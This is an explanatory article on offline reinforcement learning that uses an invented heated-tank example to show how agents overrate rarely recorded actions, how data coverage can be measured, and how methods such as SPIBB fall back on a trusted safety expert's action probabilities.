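# How reinforcement learning agents fall back on a safety expert where their training data is thin

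## Why agents trained on fixed data go wrong where the data is thin

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from numerical rewards how to make a sequence of decisions. Most of its algorithms learn by trial and error. Errors in a hospital, vehicle or chemical plant can injure people or wreck equipment, so engineers often prefer to train the agent on records of past operation. An agent trained this way tends to misjudge actions that rarely or never appear in the records. One remedy is to pair it with a safety expert, a decision rule that people already trust to act safely. The agent follows the expert where records are scarce and pursues reward elsewhere.

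### Basic terms

The state describes the situation at one moment, the action is what the agent does in it, and the reward is a number that scores the result. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, states the agent's goal as the highest expected discounted return, which is the sum

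r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the coming rewards and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10.

The action value, written Q(s, a), is the expected discounted return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy thereafter. An agent that knew Q for the best policy could simply pick the action with the highest value in each state. Q-learning, a large family of algorithms, estimates these values by moving each estimate towards a target:

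r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. Each estimate therefore rests on other estimates.

Offline reinforcement learning means learning a policy from a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. The dataset lists states, actions, rewards and next states recorded under another policy, such as a physician's treatment of patients. Behaviour cloning, a simpler method, ignores the rewards and trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. Offline reinforcement learning aims to do better than the recorded behaviour. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that this requires answering "what if" questions about actions other than the ones in the data. How well those questions can be answered depends on coverage, the amount of data on a state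 or on a particular action in that state.

### A heated tank

In an invented example, a controller sets a tank's heater to low, medium or high. The dataset contains 54 decisions made in the state where the temperature is close to its upper limit.

| Heater setting | Uses in the data | Result | True action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Medium | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| High | 2 | +9 with probability 0.8, −56 with probability 0.2 | −4 |

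High heat usually finishes the batch early, but one time in five the tank overshoots its limit and the batch is lost. The true value of high heat is 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 56 = −4, so medium heat is the best choice. For simplicity, we assume the data give the exact values of low and medium heat.

### Lucky estimates

An agent can use these records by averaging the results of each action and choosing the action with the highest average. There is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 probability that both recorded uses of high heat ended well. If they did, the average for high heat is 9, and the agent will pick it every time the tank nears its limit.

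Averaged over all the datasets that chance might have produced, the mean of two samples is −4, which is correct. But the agent chooses the setting with the highest estimate, so it acts on the estimate for high heat when it is too high and ignores it when it is too low. Over many such datasets, the agent would expect an average of 0.64 × 9 + 0.36 × 6 = 7.92 and would actually get 0.64 × (−4) + 0.36 × 6 = −0.4. More samples quickly reduce the problem. With 12 uses of high heat in the data, the chance that it looks better than medium is about 7%, and with 40 uses it is about 0.15%.

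*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that the same failure occurs in the multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state and several actions, or arms. The best arm always gives a reward of 1/2. Another arm appears in the data only once and happened to give a reward of 1 that time, so it ranks first. The error persists even when nearly all the data come from the best arm. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which all but one of the observations come from the best arm. It recommends ranking arms by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus an allowance for a small sample.

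When decisions come in sequence, the error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose the tank was cooler one step earlier and γ is 0.9. The future part of the target for that earlier state should be 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, but if the agent estimates that high heat is worth 9, it will be 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. This inflated value then raises the targets for the states before it. An agent that could still experiment would soon try high heat, see the tank overshoot and lower its estimate. *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) stresses that offline training lacks this self-correction, and that the damage grows as the dataset shrinks.

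The problem is worse for actions with no data than for actions with two samples, because a neural network outputs a value for them anyway. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) called the resulting mistakes extrapolation error and studied them on Hopper, a simulated robot. It tested DDPG, an algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and another to estimate Q. In one experiment, two DDPG agents learned from the same stream of data, but only one controlled the robot. The agent that did not control it did far worse in every trial. In a second experiment, the learner received a million transitions from an agent that was already competent. The learner soon chose actions the competent agent would not have taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. A large and deliberately varied dataset did not stabilise the estimates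 either.

Levine and colleagues reproduce a result on another simulated robot in which the return first rises and then collapses as training continues, and larger datasets generally do not prevent the collapse. The data need to cover the actions that the agent comes to prefer, but those actions tend to lie outside the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) tests this on D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets. The recorded actions had on average about 0.6 to 0.8 of the largest possible magnitude, while the actions with the highest learned Q almost always lay at the edge of the permitted range. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that algorithms in process control, the field to which the tank belongs, often minimise costs, so the same error appears as cost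 estimates that are too low.

Agents trained on fixed data can still perform well. Levine and colleagues cite QT-Opt, a Q-learning system that learned to grasp objects effectively from about 500,000 logged attempts, although it improved considerably with further practice on the robot.

### Small departures that grow

Behaviour cloning takes no maximum over estimated values, so estimates that are too high by chance don't affect its choices. A perfect clone of the tank records would choose high heat about twice in 54 decisions. But no clone is perfect. Santana attributes the errors to a network too small to capture the expert's behaviour, too few demonstrations, random events in the environment, noisy sensors, and demonstrators who make mistakes. Each error can take the agent to a state that the demonstrator seldom visited, where the data are thinner and the next error is therefore more likely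 and probably larger. A cloned controller that heats the tank slightly too long reaches temperatures that the operators never allowed, and it has no record of what they would have done.

Levine and colleagues give the standard bound for this compounding error. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on states like those in the data, and a run lasts H steps. The best available guarantee on the expected number of mistakes then grows as H²ε, because the policy can make a mistake at any of the H steps, and each mistake may lead to more on all the remaining steps. If an expert instead labels the states that the learner itself visits, a procedure known as DAgger, the guarantee improves to Hε. For ε = 0.001 and H = 100, ignoring constants, the bound falls from 10 mistakes to 0.1.

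These figures are worst cases, and *Learning When to Stop* (2026) points to recent theory with guarantees that, under certain conditions, do not worsen as the run gets longer. Continuous control, such as steering a car or moving a robot arm, looks harder. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), errors there can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and no change to the learning procedure alone can rule this out. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) includes a proof in which the expected gap between two trajectories grows by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a set size. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that low error on recorded actions does not guarantee success in operation, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states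 the policy meets.

Levine and colleagues note that unfamiliar states cause problems only when the policy runs, because training updates value estimates only at recorded states. Unfamiliar actions also distort the training itself, because the Q-learning target takes a maximum over actions that include them. An agent that maximises reward from fixed data can have both problems. It learns from just two samples to prefer high heat, which then takes the tank to temperatures for which the agent has no data.

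### The safety expert

A safety expert is a policy that people trust to act safely, such as a rule-based controller, a human operator, or a policy trained under constraints. Papers also call it the baseline, reference or guide policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) describes two common ways a usable policy comes to exist before the offline agent does. Engineers train a policy in a simulator and then run it in the real environment, or they design a system by hand from expert knowledge and later want to optimise it.

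Verma, Bharadwaj and colleagues proposed in *Guiding Offline Reinforcement Learning Using a Safety Expert* that the agent should mimic a safety expert in states that rarely appear in the dataset, while still pursuing long-term reward. Verma, Kalwar and colleagues later presented the idea as an addition to any offline algorithm that estimates values. An expert can also take control while an agent is still learning by trial and error.

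Near the temperature limit, the tank's safety expert chooses low, medium and high heat with probabilities 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. Over 54 decisions, it would choose low heat about 38 times, medium 13 or 14 times and high about 3 times, close to the counts in the dataset. Its expected result is 0.7 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × (−4) = 4.8, well above the reward maximiser's average of −0.4 but below the 6 from steady medium heat. An agent that copied the expert everywhere would avoid the worst mistake but give up the gain from medium heat, for which the data are fairly good.

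### Three meanings of "safe"

Laroche and colleagues call safety in reinforcement learning "an overloaded term", and methods described as safe can offer quite different guarantees. They define safe policy improvement as finding a policy whose expected return is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ζ below the baseline's. The probability reflects uncertainty about the true environment given the dataset. Always choosing high heat falls 8.8 short of the tank's expert, so it fails this test for any reasonable ζ.

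In constrained reinforcement learning, safety is a limit on cost. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, by Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, describes the usual form, in which the agent maximises expected reward while keeping its expected cost over a run within a bound. Yao, Cen and colleagues work on the offline version, where the agent must learn from a dataset collected beforehand how to meet the constraints. For the tank, we might assign a cost of 1 to every overshoot and allow an average cost of 0.02 per decision. The expert overshoots with probability 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so its average cost is within the limit.

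In the strictest sense, safety means that no catastrophic events occur. *Learning to Undo* (2025) describes VELM, a method by Wang and Zhu that learns a symbolic model of the environment and confines the agent to regions formally proven safe. Such proofs become difficult when the environment is large or highly random. The tank's own expert is unsafe by this standard because it sometimes uses high heat.

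A policy can satisfy one of these definitions and violate the others. For example, a controller that chooses medium heat with probability 0.88 and high heat with probability 0.12 has an expected result of 4.8, the same as the expert's, so it counts as no worse than the baseline. But it overshoots in 2.4% of decisions, more than twice the expert's rate, and exceeds the cost limit of 0.02.

Because the mean doesn't show this difference, researchers also report conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean result over a chosen percentage of runs with the worst results. Here, a run is one decision near the limit. The expert's worst 5% of runs are the 1% that overshoot, at −56 each, and 4% that use low heat, at 5 each, so its 5%-CVaR is −7.2. The mixed controller's worst 5% are the 2.4% that overshoot and 2.6% that use medium heat, so its 5%-CVaR is −23.8.

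The CVaR depends heavily on what counts as a run. Laroche and colleagues generated a dataset, trained a policy on it and computed that policy's performance 100,000 times, so their CVaR averages over the unluckiest datasets. A reward maximiser on the tank would score either −4 or 6 in each repetition, and its 5%-CVaR would be −4. The −56 never appears in that calculation because each score is already an average over good and bad outcomes.

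## Measuring how well the data covers a state

An agent that falls back on a safety expert where data are scarce needs a measure of how scarce they are. Usually this is a number that the agent compares with a threshold. This comparison, called the gate, decides in each state whether the agent defers, meaning that it uses the expert's action instead of its own. For the tank, we can get the number by counting records. Most robots and vehicles have continuous sensor readings that almost never repeat exactly, so their designers have to estimate it.

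### Exact, binned and hashed counts

The exact count N(s, a) is the number of records that pair state s with action a, and the state count N(s) is the sum of these over all actions. Near the tank's limit, N(s, low) = 40, N(s, medium) = 12 and N(s, high) = 2, so N(s) = 54. Counts have the advantage of relating directly to reliability, because the random error of an average shrinks as 1/√N. If two actions have equally variable results, an average over 40 uses is about 4.5 times as precise as an average over two.

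Even a large dataset can contain very few examples of some state-action pairs. Laroche and colleagues ran tests in a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves, which makes only 100 pairs. Their baseline took some actions so rarely that some pairs appeared only once or twice, even in big datasets.

Exact counts stop working when states are continuous. A thermometer that reads to a thousandth of a degree rarely gives the same reading twice, so nearly every count is 0 or 1. The usual fix is to divide each reading into bins and count the records in each combination of bins, called a cell. "Close to the upper limit" is already such a bin, and the method works well for a single temperature. But k bins in each of d dimensions make k^d cells. HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot often used as a test, has 17 state dimensions, so 10 bins in each make 10^17 cells. A million data points can occupy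 at most one cell in 100 billion. Recorded states cluster, but a small change in any one of the 17 readings can still move the robot into an empty cell.

Coarser bins don't help much. Two bins per dimension make 131,072 cells, with about eight data points each on average, but each bin then covers half of a sensor's range. A tank just below its temperature limit would share a bin with one that is only warm.

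Hashed counts save memory. A hash function turns each cell's label into a code of fixed length, and the program keeps one counter per code. However, unrelated cells can share a code. With 20-bit codes there are about 1.05 million counters. If a million data points all lie in different cells and the hash scatters them at random, about 61% of the counters will be above zero, so a state unlike anything in the data has a 61% chance of being counted as seen. Longer codes make these collisions rare, but the counts are then the same as for the bins, mostly zero. Another type of hash sets each bit according to which side of a random plane the state lies on. Similar states then tend to share a code, although a plane can still separate close neighbours.

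### Pseudo-counts based on distance

A pseudo-count gives partial credit for similar data. Laroche and colleagues needed one for SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version of their algorithm, which copies the expert's action probabilities where counts are low. They defined it as

Ñ(s, a) = Σ max(0, 1 − d(s, sᵢ))

where the sum runs over the data points with the same action a, and d is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two states. The input is a state and an action, and the output is a number that need not be whole. Suppose four data points with the right action lie at distances 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. They add 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, so the pseudo-count is 1.4. (That it equals the last distance is a coincidence.) A fifth data point in exactly the same state but with a different action would add nothing.

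This formula was used on a simulated helicopter with nine possible thrusts, a task chosen partly because Euclidean distance made sense there. In general, the result depends on the units. If the four distances above are in degrees Celsius, converting to Fahrenheit multiplies them by 1.8, and the pseudo-count falls from 1.4 to 0.74 although the data haven't changed. Distances also grow with the number of dimensions. Two HalfCheetah states that differ by 0.25 in each of 17 readings are 1.03 apart, so neither adds anything to the other's count.

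Many rough matches can also create false confidence. A hundred data points at distance 0.9 give a pseudo-count of 10, the same as ten exact matches. If they all lie across a threshold from the state being assessed, such as the temperature at which a reaction starts to run away, they are weak evidence about that state. When actions are continuous, exactly the same action rarely recurs, so the formula also needs a distance between actions.

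### Density models

A density model estimates how concentrated the data are around a state, or around a state and action together. Detectors often report the negative logarithm of the density, so a high score means an unfamiliar state. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in control tasks, includes two classical density methods.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point x lies from the mean of the data, relative to their spread:

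(x − μ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean, Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the readings vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the matrix invertible. With a single reading and no correction, the score is ((x − μ)/σ)², where σ is the standard deviation. The method treats the data as one roughly elliptical cloud. Suppose a plant always runs its tanks at either 60 °C or 80 °C, equally often. The mean is 70 and the standard deviation is 10, so both normal temperatures score 1, while 70 °C scores 0 and is rated the most familiar temperature, even though no tank has ever held it.

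Kernel density estimation avoids this by placing a small bump on every data point:

p(x) = (1 / nhᵈ) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

K is the shape of the bump, h its width, n the number of data points and d the number of dimensions. The pseudo-count of Laroche and colleagues is a sum of this type, with a cone-shaped bump of width 1 and no division by n. It therefore has the same problems. If h is too small, every new state looks unfamiliar, and if it is too large, the gaps between clusters disappear. High dimensions make the estimate less accurate and the computation slower.

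Neural networks can learn more complicated densities. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained a normalising flow, a network that gradually transforms data into standard Gaussian noise, on observations from successful robot runs. Computing an observation's density with the flow requires adding up how much the flow stretches or compresses space along the whole path, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. They instead transformed the observation into noise and took the squared length of the result, which should be small if the observation resembles the training data.

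### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) avoids estimating a density at all. It uses two neural networks. The target network g has random weights that never change, and training adjusts the predictor network f to reproduce the target's outputs on the dataset. The score for a new input x is the remaining error:

‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The predictor's error is small on familiar inputs, where it has learned the target's outputs, and usually larger on unfamiliar ones, where it has not been trained to match the target's random function.

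The input to RND can vary. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) applies RND to observations after the policy's encoder has compressed them, so the score doesn't reflect differences that the encoder discards. Xu and colleagues use the planned actions as input along with the observation. In both cases the score has no natural unit, so it needs a threshold. Both groups set one with conformal prediction, which uses the scores from a set of successful runs to find a limit that a chosen share of new successful runs should stay under. The limit varies over the course of a run because the scores do. Conformal prediction controls false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

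RND can overestimate or underestimate how unfamiliar an input is. A predictor that is too small leaves large errors even on familiar data, so Römer and colleagues make theirs slightly larger than the target. A predictor that generalises well can match the target on inputs it has never seen. Fixed datasets add another problem, because training passes over the same records many times and the predictor can learn a pair that occurs twice almost as well as one that occurs 40 times. High heat in the tank would then look familiar, although two results are far too few to estimate its value.

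### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same job from different random starting points, often on different resamples of the data. The models tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where each has to guess. With M models and outputs y₁ to y_M, the usual score is their variance:

(1/M) Σ ‖yₘ − ȳ‖²

where ȳ is the average output. Models that predict the next state take a state and an action as input. Models that choose an action take only the state, as in *EnsembleDAgger* by Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), which hands control to the expert when the variance of the proposed actions is too high.

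The members of an ensemble can agree and still be wrong. Suppose both uses of high heat in the tank records gave +9, and each member averages results over a random resample of the 54 records. About 13% of the resamples will contain neither use of high heat, but every other member will estimate the value of high heat at exactly 9. The variance among those members is zero, even though the true value is −4. Neural networks with similar designs can make the same mistake when they extrapolate in similar ways, and the mistake is harder to see.

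The threshold may also not suit every learner. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) examines a method that penalises a learner whenever disagreement within an ensemble of cloned policies exceeds a threshold, set above the disagreement on nearly all the expert's data. For learners that drew their actions from a beta distribution, which has a bounded range, disagreement often stayed below the threshold. Their rewards were therefore almost uniformly positive and hardly distinguished one state from another.

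### State coverage and state-action coverage

Several of these measures can use either the state alone or the state and action together, and the choice affects which actions the gate allows. In the tank example, the data contain 54 visits near the limit, but only two of them use high heat. A gate that requires 50 visits to a state would let the agent act there, and the agent may well choose high heat. A gate that requires ten uses of the chosen action in that state would allow low and medium heat but defer to the expert on high heat.

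Verma, Kalwar and colleagues, whose agent imitates a safety expert in uncertain states, measure uncertainty by how often a state appears in the dataset. By itself, this count would miss how rarely the data includes high heat, which makes up 2 of 54 decisions. Raising the threshold is inefficient because, at that rate, we would expect to need about 324 visits before the data contained 12 uses of high heat. A threshold of 324 would also make the agent defer to the expert on low heat long after its value was clear.

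Counting state-action pairs also detects unfamiliar states, because a pair's count N(s, a) can never exceed its state's count N(s). But it spreads the same data more thinly. HalfCheetah has six action dimensions, so a density model of states and actions together has to cover 23 dimensions instead of 17. State coverage is still useful as a quick warning that the agent has moved outside the data altogether, but it can't show whether the data support a particular action.

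### How well detectors work in control tasks

Two 2026 studies by the same group compare many of these measures. In OOD-RL-Bench, Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft with eight state readings and four actions. They fitted the detectors to 30 normal runs, then introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings and a stuck engine control. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) extended the comparison to 15 detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Its main results cover the four faults that could be applied consistently in every environment.

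Both studies report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal time steps that trigger an alarm when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the time steps affected by a fault. A detector that guesses at random would score about 0.95.

| Detector | Input | LunarLander, nine faults | Six environments, four faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | State | 0.609 | 0.608 |
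| Mahalanobis distance | State | 0.743 | 0.385 |
| Mahalanobis distance | State and action | not tested | 0.350 |
| Ensemble disagreement | State and action | 0.642 | 0.345 |
| PEDM | State, action and next state | 0.378 | 0.220 |
| ACTI | State, action and next state | not tested | 0.128 |

The coverage measures perform poorly in both columns, though the columns are not directly comparable because the LunarLander tests include some faults that are especially hard to detect. Even at 0.345, a gate that caught 95% of faulty steps would hand control to the expert on about a third of normal ones. With stricter thresholds that gave alarms on about 5% of normal steps, the average delay in detecting a fault in the larger study was 27 steps for ensemble disagreement, 47 for kernel density and 53 for Mahalanobis distance.

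PEDM and ACTI do better because they also use the result of an action. PEDM predicts the next state with an ensemble and measures how far the actual next state is from its predictions. ACTI, which the larger study introduces, compares how likely a transition is forwards and backwards, although a simpler version that used only the forward direction did about as well. Because both methods need the result before they can score an action, they can prompt the agent to defer at the next step but can't prevent the first bad action. A gate that must decide before the tank's heater switches to high can use only the state and the proposed action.

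The results also show that kernel density works less well in high dimensions. The studies report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a normal one, with 0.5 for guessing. In the larger study, kernel density scored 0.816 on LunarLander, compared with 0.753 for Mahalanobis distance. On Humanoid, a simulated body with 45 state readings, kernel density scored 0.666, compared with 0.959 for Mahalanobis distance. Adding the action to Mahalanobis distance improved AUROC in only three of the six environments. This is weak evidence about cases like the tank, because the tested policies nearly always chose the same action in a given state, so the action added little information.

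Subtle changes are harder to detect than large ones. When OOD-RL-Bench scaled the lander's movements, PEDM's false-alarm rate was 0.695 at a severity of 0.1 and 0.170 at a severity of 0.8. Delayed readings were always hard to detect because an observation from a few steps earlier looks normal. Even the best detector for them had a false-alarm rate of 0.846.

Some published accuracy figures may be too high because many scores rise as a run goes on, even when nothing is wrong. A test that compares the steps after a fault with the steps before it will count this rise as a successful detection. On fault-free LunarLander runs, labelling the later steps as faulty produced AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.68 for ensemble disagreement and Mahalanobis distance. Both studies therefore compare each faulty step with the same moment in a matching normal run. With this control, the AUROC of a detector based on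 how quickly nearby trajectories separate fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

These experiments test faults, which are not quite the same as thin data. The closest case is the stuck engine control, because it sends the lander into states its policy would normally avoid. In OOD-RL-Bench, kernel density was the best at separating those steps from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.919, but the threshold that caught 95% of them also flagged 51% of normal steps. Neither study includes RND. Xu and colleagues compared RND with other scores on robot manipulation, and their flow-based score performed best overall, but they measured how well each score predicted task failure.

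### Why coverage is not danger

Even a perfect measure of coverage would not identify which states are dangerous. By the standard of 50 visits, the data covers the tank well near its temperature limit, where a batch can be lost. A tank that has cooled to room temperature during a holiday shutdown may hardly appear in the data, but any heater setting is safe there for a while. A gate based on state counts would therefore defer to the expert when the tank is cold and let the agent act near the limit.

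More records of high heat would improve the agent's estimate of the value of high heat, but they would make the agent safer only if the reward penalizes the loss of a batch. If the reward measured only how quickly batches finish, the extra records would make the agent more confident in choosing high heat.

Some methods treat familiar states as safe. In *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2025) steer the agent towards regions where the data are dense, which they describe as safe. Menda and colleagues state the underlying assumption that an expert avoids failures and rarely goes near them, so states unlike those in the expert's records are probably closer to failure. This is reasonable for demonstrations by a cautious driver, but much weaker for a plant that routinely runs close to its limits or a dataset that includes accidents.

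Unfamiliar states can also be harmless. Xu and colleagues gave a towel-folding robot a crumpled towel with a blue spatula beside it, neither of which was in its training data. It usually failed but sometimes folded the towel. Römer and colleagues try to separate such cases by combining RND with a measure of how uncertain the policy is about its next actions. Their system raises an alarm only when both scores are high. This should reduce false alarms, but it can miss a policy that is confidently wrong. For example, an agent that has seen two lucky results from high heat will choose it every time, so its uncertainty about the action is zero.

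## Copying the expert's action probabilities where counts are low

Counting state-action pairs shows that the tank's records contain too little evidence about high heat, but the agent still needs a rule for how often to use it. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the method of Laroche and colleagues, gives each rare action the same probability as the safety expert does, and optimises only the choice among the other actions. Avoiding every rare action would work in the tank but is risky in general, because an expert may have a good reason to use an action rarely. For example, an emergency valve should stay available even if it opened only twice last year.

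### How SPIBB builds a policy

SPIBB needs the dataset, a count threshold N₀ and the expert's probability b(a | s) of taking each action in each state. (If nobody knows these probabilities, the dataset can supply estimates, as *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in work that combines safe policy improvement with a shield against unsafe actions.) Training goes as follows:

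1. Count the records of every state-action pair. Pairs with fewer than N₀ records are rare, and together they form what the paper calls the bootstrapped set. All other pairs are common.
2. Estimate a model of the environment from the dataset, using the average reward of each pair and the share of its records that led to each next state.
3. Compute the action values Q of the current policy in this model.
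4. Update the policy in every state. Each rare action keeps the expert's probability, and all the remaining probability goes to the common action with the highest Q.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues prove that this procedure converges. The resulting policy has the highest return in the estimated model among all policies that copy the expert on rare pairs.

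The table shows the outcome for the tank when both recorded uses of high heat ended well, so that its estimated value is 9.

| Policy | Low | Medium | High | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety expert | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Unconstrained agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | −4 |
| SPIBB, threshold 10 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| SPIBB, threshold 20 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 4.8 |

With a threshold of 10, only high heat is rare. It keeps its probability of 0.05, and the other 0.95 goes to medium heat, which has a higher estimate than low heat. With a threshold of 20, medium heat is rare too, so low heat is the only common action. It receives the remaining 0.70, and SPIBB returns the expert's policy exactly. For these records, thresholds from 3 to 12 give the better policy, and higher ones give the expert's.

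The estimate of 9 is still 13 too high, but this does no harm because both policies use high heat equally often. The model overrates each of them by 0.05 × 13 = 0.65. It predicts 6.15 for the new policy and 5.45 for the expert, a gain of 0.7, which matches the true gain of 5.5 − 4.8 = 0.7. The tank still overshoots in 1% of decisions, as before.

### Capping rare actions instead of copying them

Laroche and colleagues also tested a variant in which the expert's probability is only an upper limit for rare actions. It goes through the actions from highest Q to lowest, giving each rare action at most the expert's probability, until it reaches the first common action, which receives all the remaining probability. They call the original Π_b-SPIBB and the variant Π_≤b-SPIBB.

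If the estimate for high heat is 9, both versions give the same policy. A neural network could instead give an estimate of 3, although the average of two results could not. The capped version would then drop high heat and always choose medium, for a true value of 6, while the original would keep high heat at 0.05 and stay at 5.5. The same happens if the tank overshot in one or both of the recorded uses. Over many datasets with these counts, the capped version would average 0.64 × 5.5 + 0.36 × 6 = 5.68, compared with −0.4 for the unconstrained agent.

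However, the capped version has no safety guarantee. It can discard a valuable action, such as opening an emergency valve, because of one or two bad results, even if operators opened the valve only when a batch was already failing. The new policy and the expert then use that action at different rates, so the errors in the action's estimate no longer cancel.

### The same rule as a training target

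SPIBB also works without an explicit model. Q-learning reaches the same policy if it replaces its usual target with

r + γ · [Σ b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + B · max Q(s′, a′)]

The sum runs over the rare actions in the next state, the maximum runs over the common ones, and B is the total probability the expert gives to the common ones. Laroche and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree when the number of states is finite.

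For the state one step before the tank nears its limit, with γ = 0.9, the future part of this target is 0.9 × (0.05 × 9 + 0.95 × 6) ≈ 5.54. Ordinary Q-learning would use 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The target is lower here because the lucky estimate of 9 has a weight of only 0.05. The true value of the future part is 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95, so some overestimation remains.

This form suits neural networks. SPIBB-DQN applies the target to DQN, a standard neural-network version of Q-learning. It uses the distance-based pseudo-counts described earlier to decide which state-action pairs are rare. A threshold of zero makes it ordinary DQN, and an infinite threshold makes it copy the expert.

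### The safety theorem

For the original version, Laroche and colleagues prove safe policy improvement, as defined earlier, with failure probability δ and margin

ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2 / N₀) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)) − g

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, V is an upper limit on the size of the return, and g is the predicted gain over the expert under the estimated model. A higher threshold shrinks the margin ζ but leaves fewer actions whose probabilities the policy can change.

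The proof first bounds how far the estimated rewards and transition probabilities of common pairs can be from the true ones. This bound shrinks as 1/√N. The logarithm appears because the bound must hold for all pairs at once and for all 2^S possible sets of next states.

Rare pairs have no useful limit of this kind. The proof gets around this by treating a common action, together with any copied actions that follow it, as one longer action that ends when the policy next chooses freely. The dataset shows how these longer actions turn out, provided that the expert collected it. Errors in the model can then change the value of any policy that copies the expert on rare pairs by at most

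(2V / (1 − γ)) · √((2 / N₀) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ))

The theorem compares two such policies, SPIBB's and the expert itself, which doubles the 2 to a 4.

### Eight million records or twenty

The theorem is reassuring only if ζ is small, and this takes a lot of data. Laroche and colleagues first give a count at which even an unconstrained reward maximiser would be safe, if every pair reached it:

N = (8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)) · ln(2SA · 2^S / δ)

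The gridworld has 25 states, four actions, a maximum return of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95. For a margin of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, the formula gives 320,000 × 25.6, or about 8.2 million records per state-action pair. SPIBB doesn't need every pair to be common, but if we ignore the predicted gain g, its theorem requires four times as many records, about 33 million, for each pair it changes.

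The experiments use thresholds of about 5 to 20. At N₀ = 20, the first term of the theorem's margin is about 128. No policy in the gridworld can lose more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this threshold.

The gap is large because the proof covers the worst case. It assumes that any state can follow any other, although a move in the gridworld leads to at most a few neighbouring squares. It also allows for errors at every common pair that all go in the most harmful direction and build up over a long run. Support for small thresholds therefore has to come from experiments.

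### Gridworld and random environments

In the gridworld, the agent starts at the bottom left and receives a reward of 1 when it reaches the top right. It moves as intended 75% of the time, sideways 20% and backwards 5%. The expert has an expected return of 0.4, and the best policy has 0.6. The 1%-CVaR is the mean over the worst 1,000 of 100,000 runs, each on a new dataset.

Unconstrained learning beat the expert on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, and its 1%-CVaR was poor even on some very large datasets. The capped version of SPIBB stayed above the expert in 1%-CVaR. The original version did slightly worse, falling a little below the expert when the threshold was low and the dataset had only ten trajectories (recorded runs). At a threshold of 20, both versions were more cautious on small datasets and still came close to the best policy on large ones.

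Three rival methods had different weaknesses:

- Robust optimisation chooses the policy with the best return in the worst environment that is consistent with the data. It stayed in the middle of the grid, where records were plentiful, and ignored the goal.
- High-confidence policy improvement blends the learned policy with the expert's in various proportions and picks the blend with the highest lower bound on held-out data. It was nearly safe but remained well short of the best policy. Its best setting asked for a confidence of only 10%.
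- Reward-adjusted learning (RaMDP) subtracts κ/√N(s, a) from each reward. It had one of the two best averages at κ = 0.003, although some runs on small datasets were catastrophic. At 0.002 it behaved much like unconstrained learning, and at 0.004 it avoided the goal.

The tank example shows why κ can be hard to set. With two lucky results for high heat, RaMDP chooses medium heat only if κ is between about 7.2 and 7.7. With a smaller κ it chooses high heat, and with a larger κ it chooses low heat because low heat has the most records.

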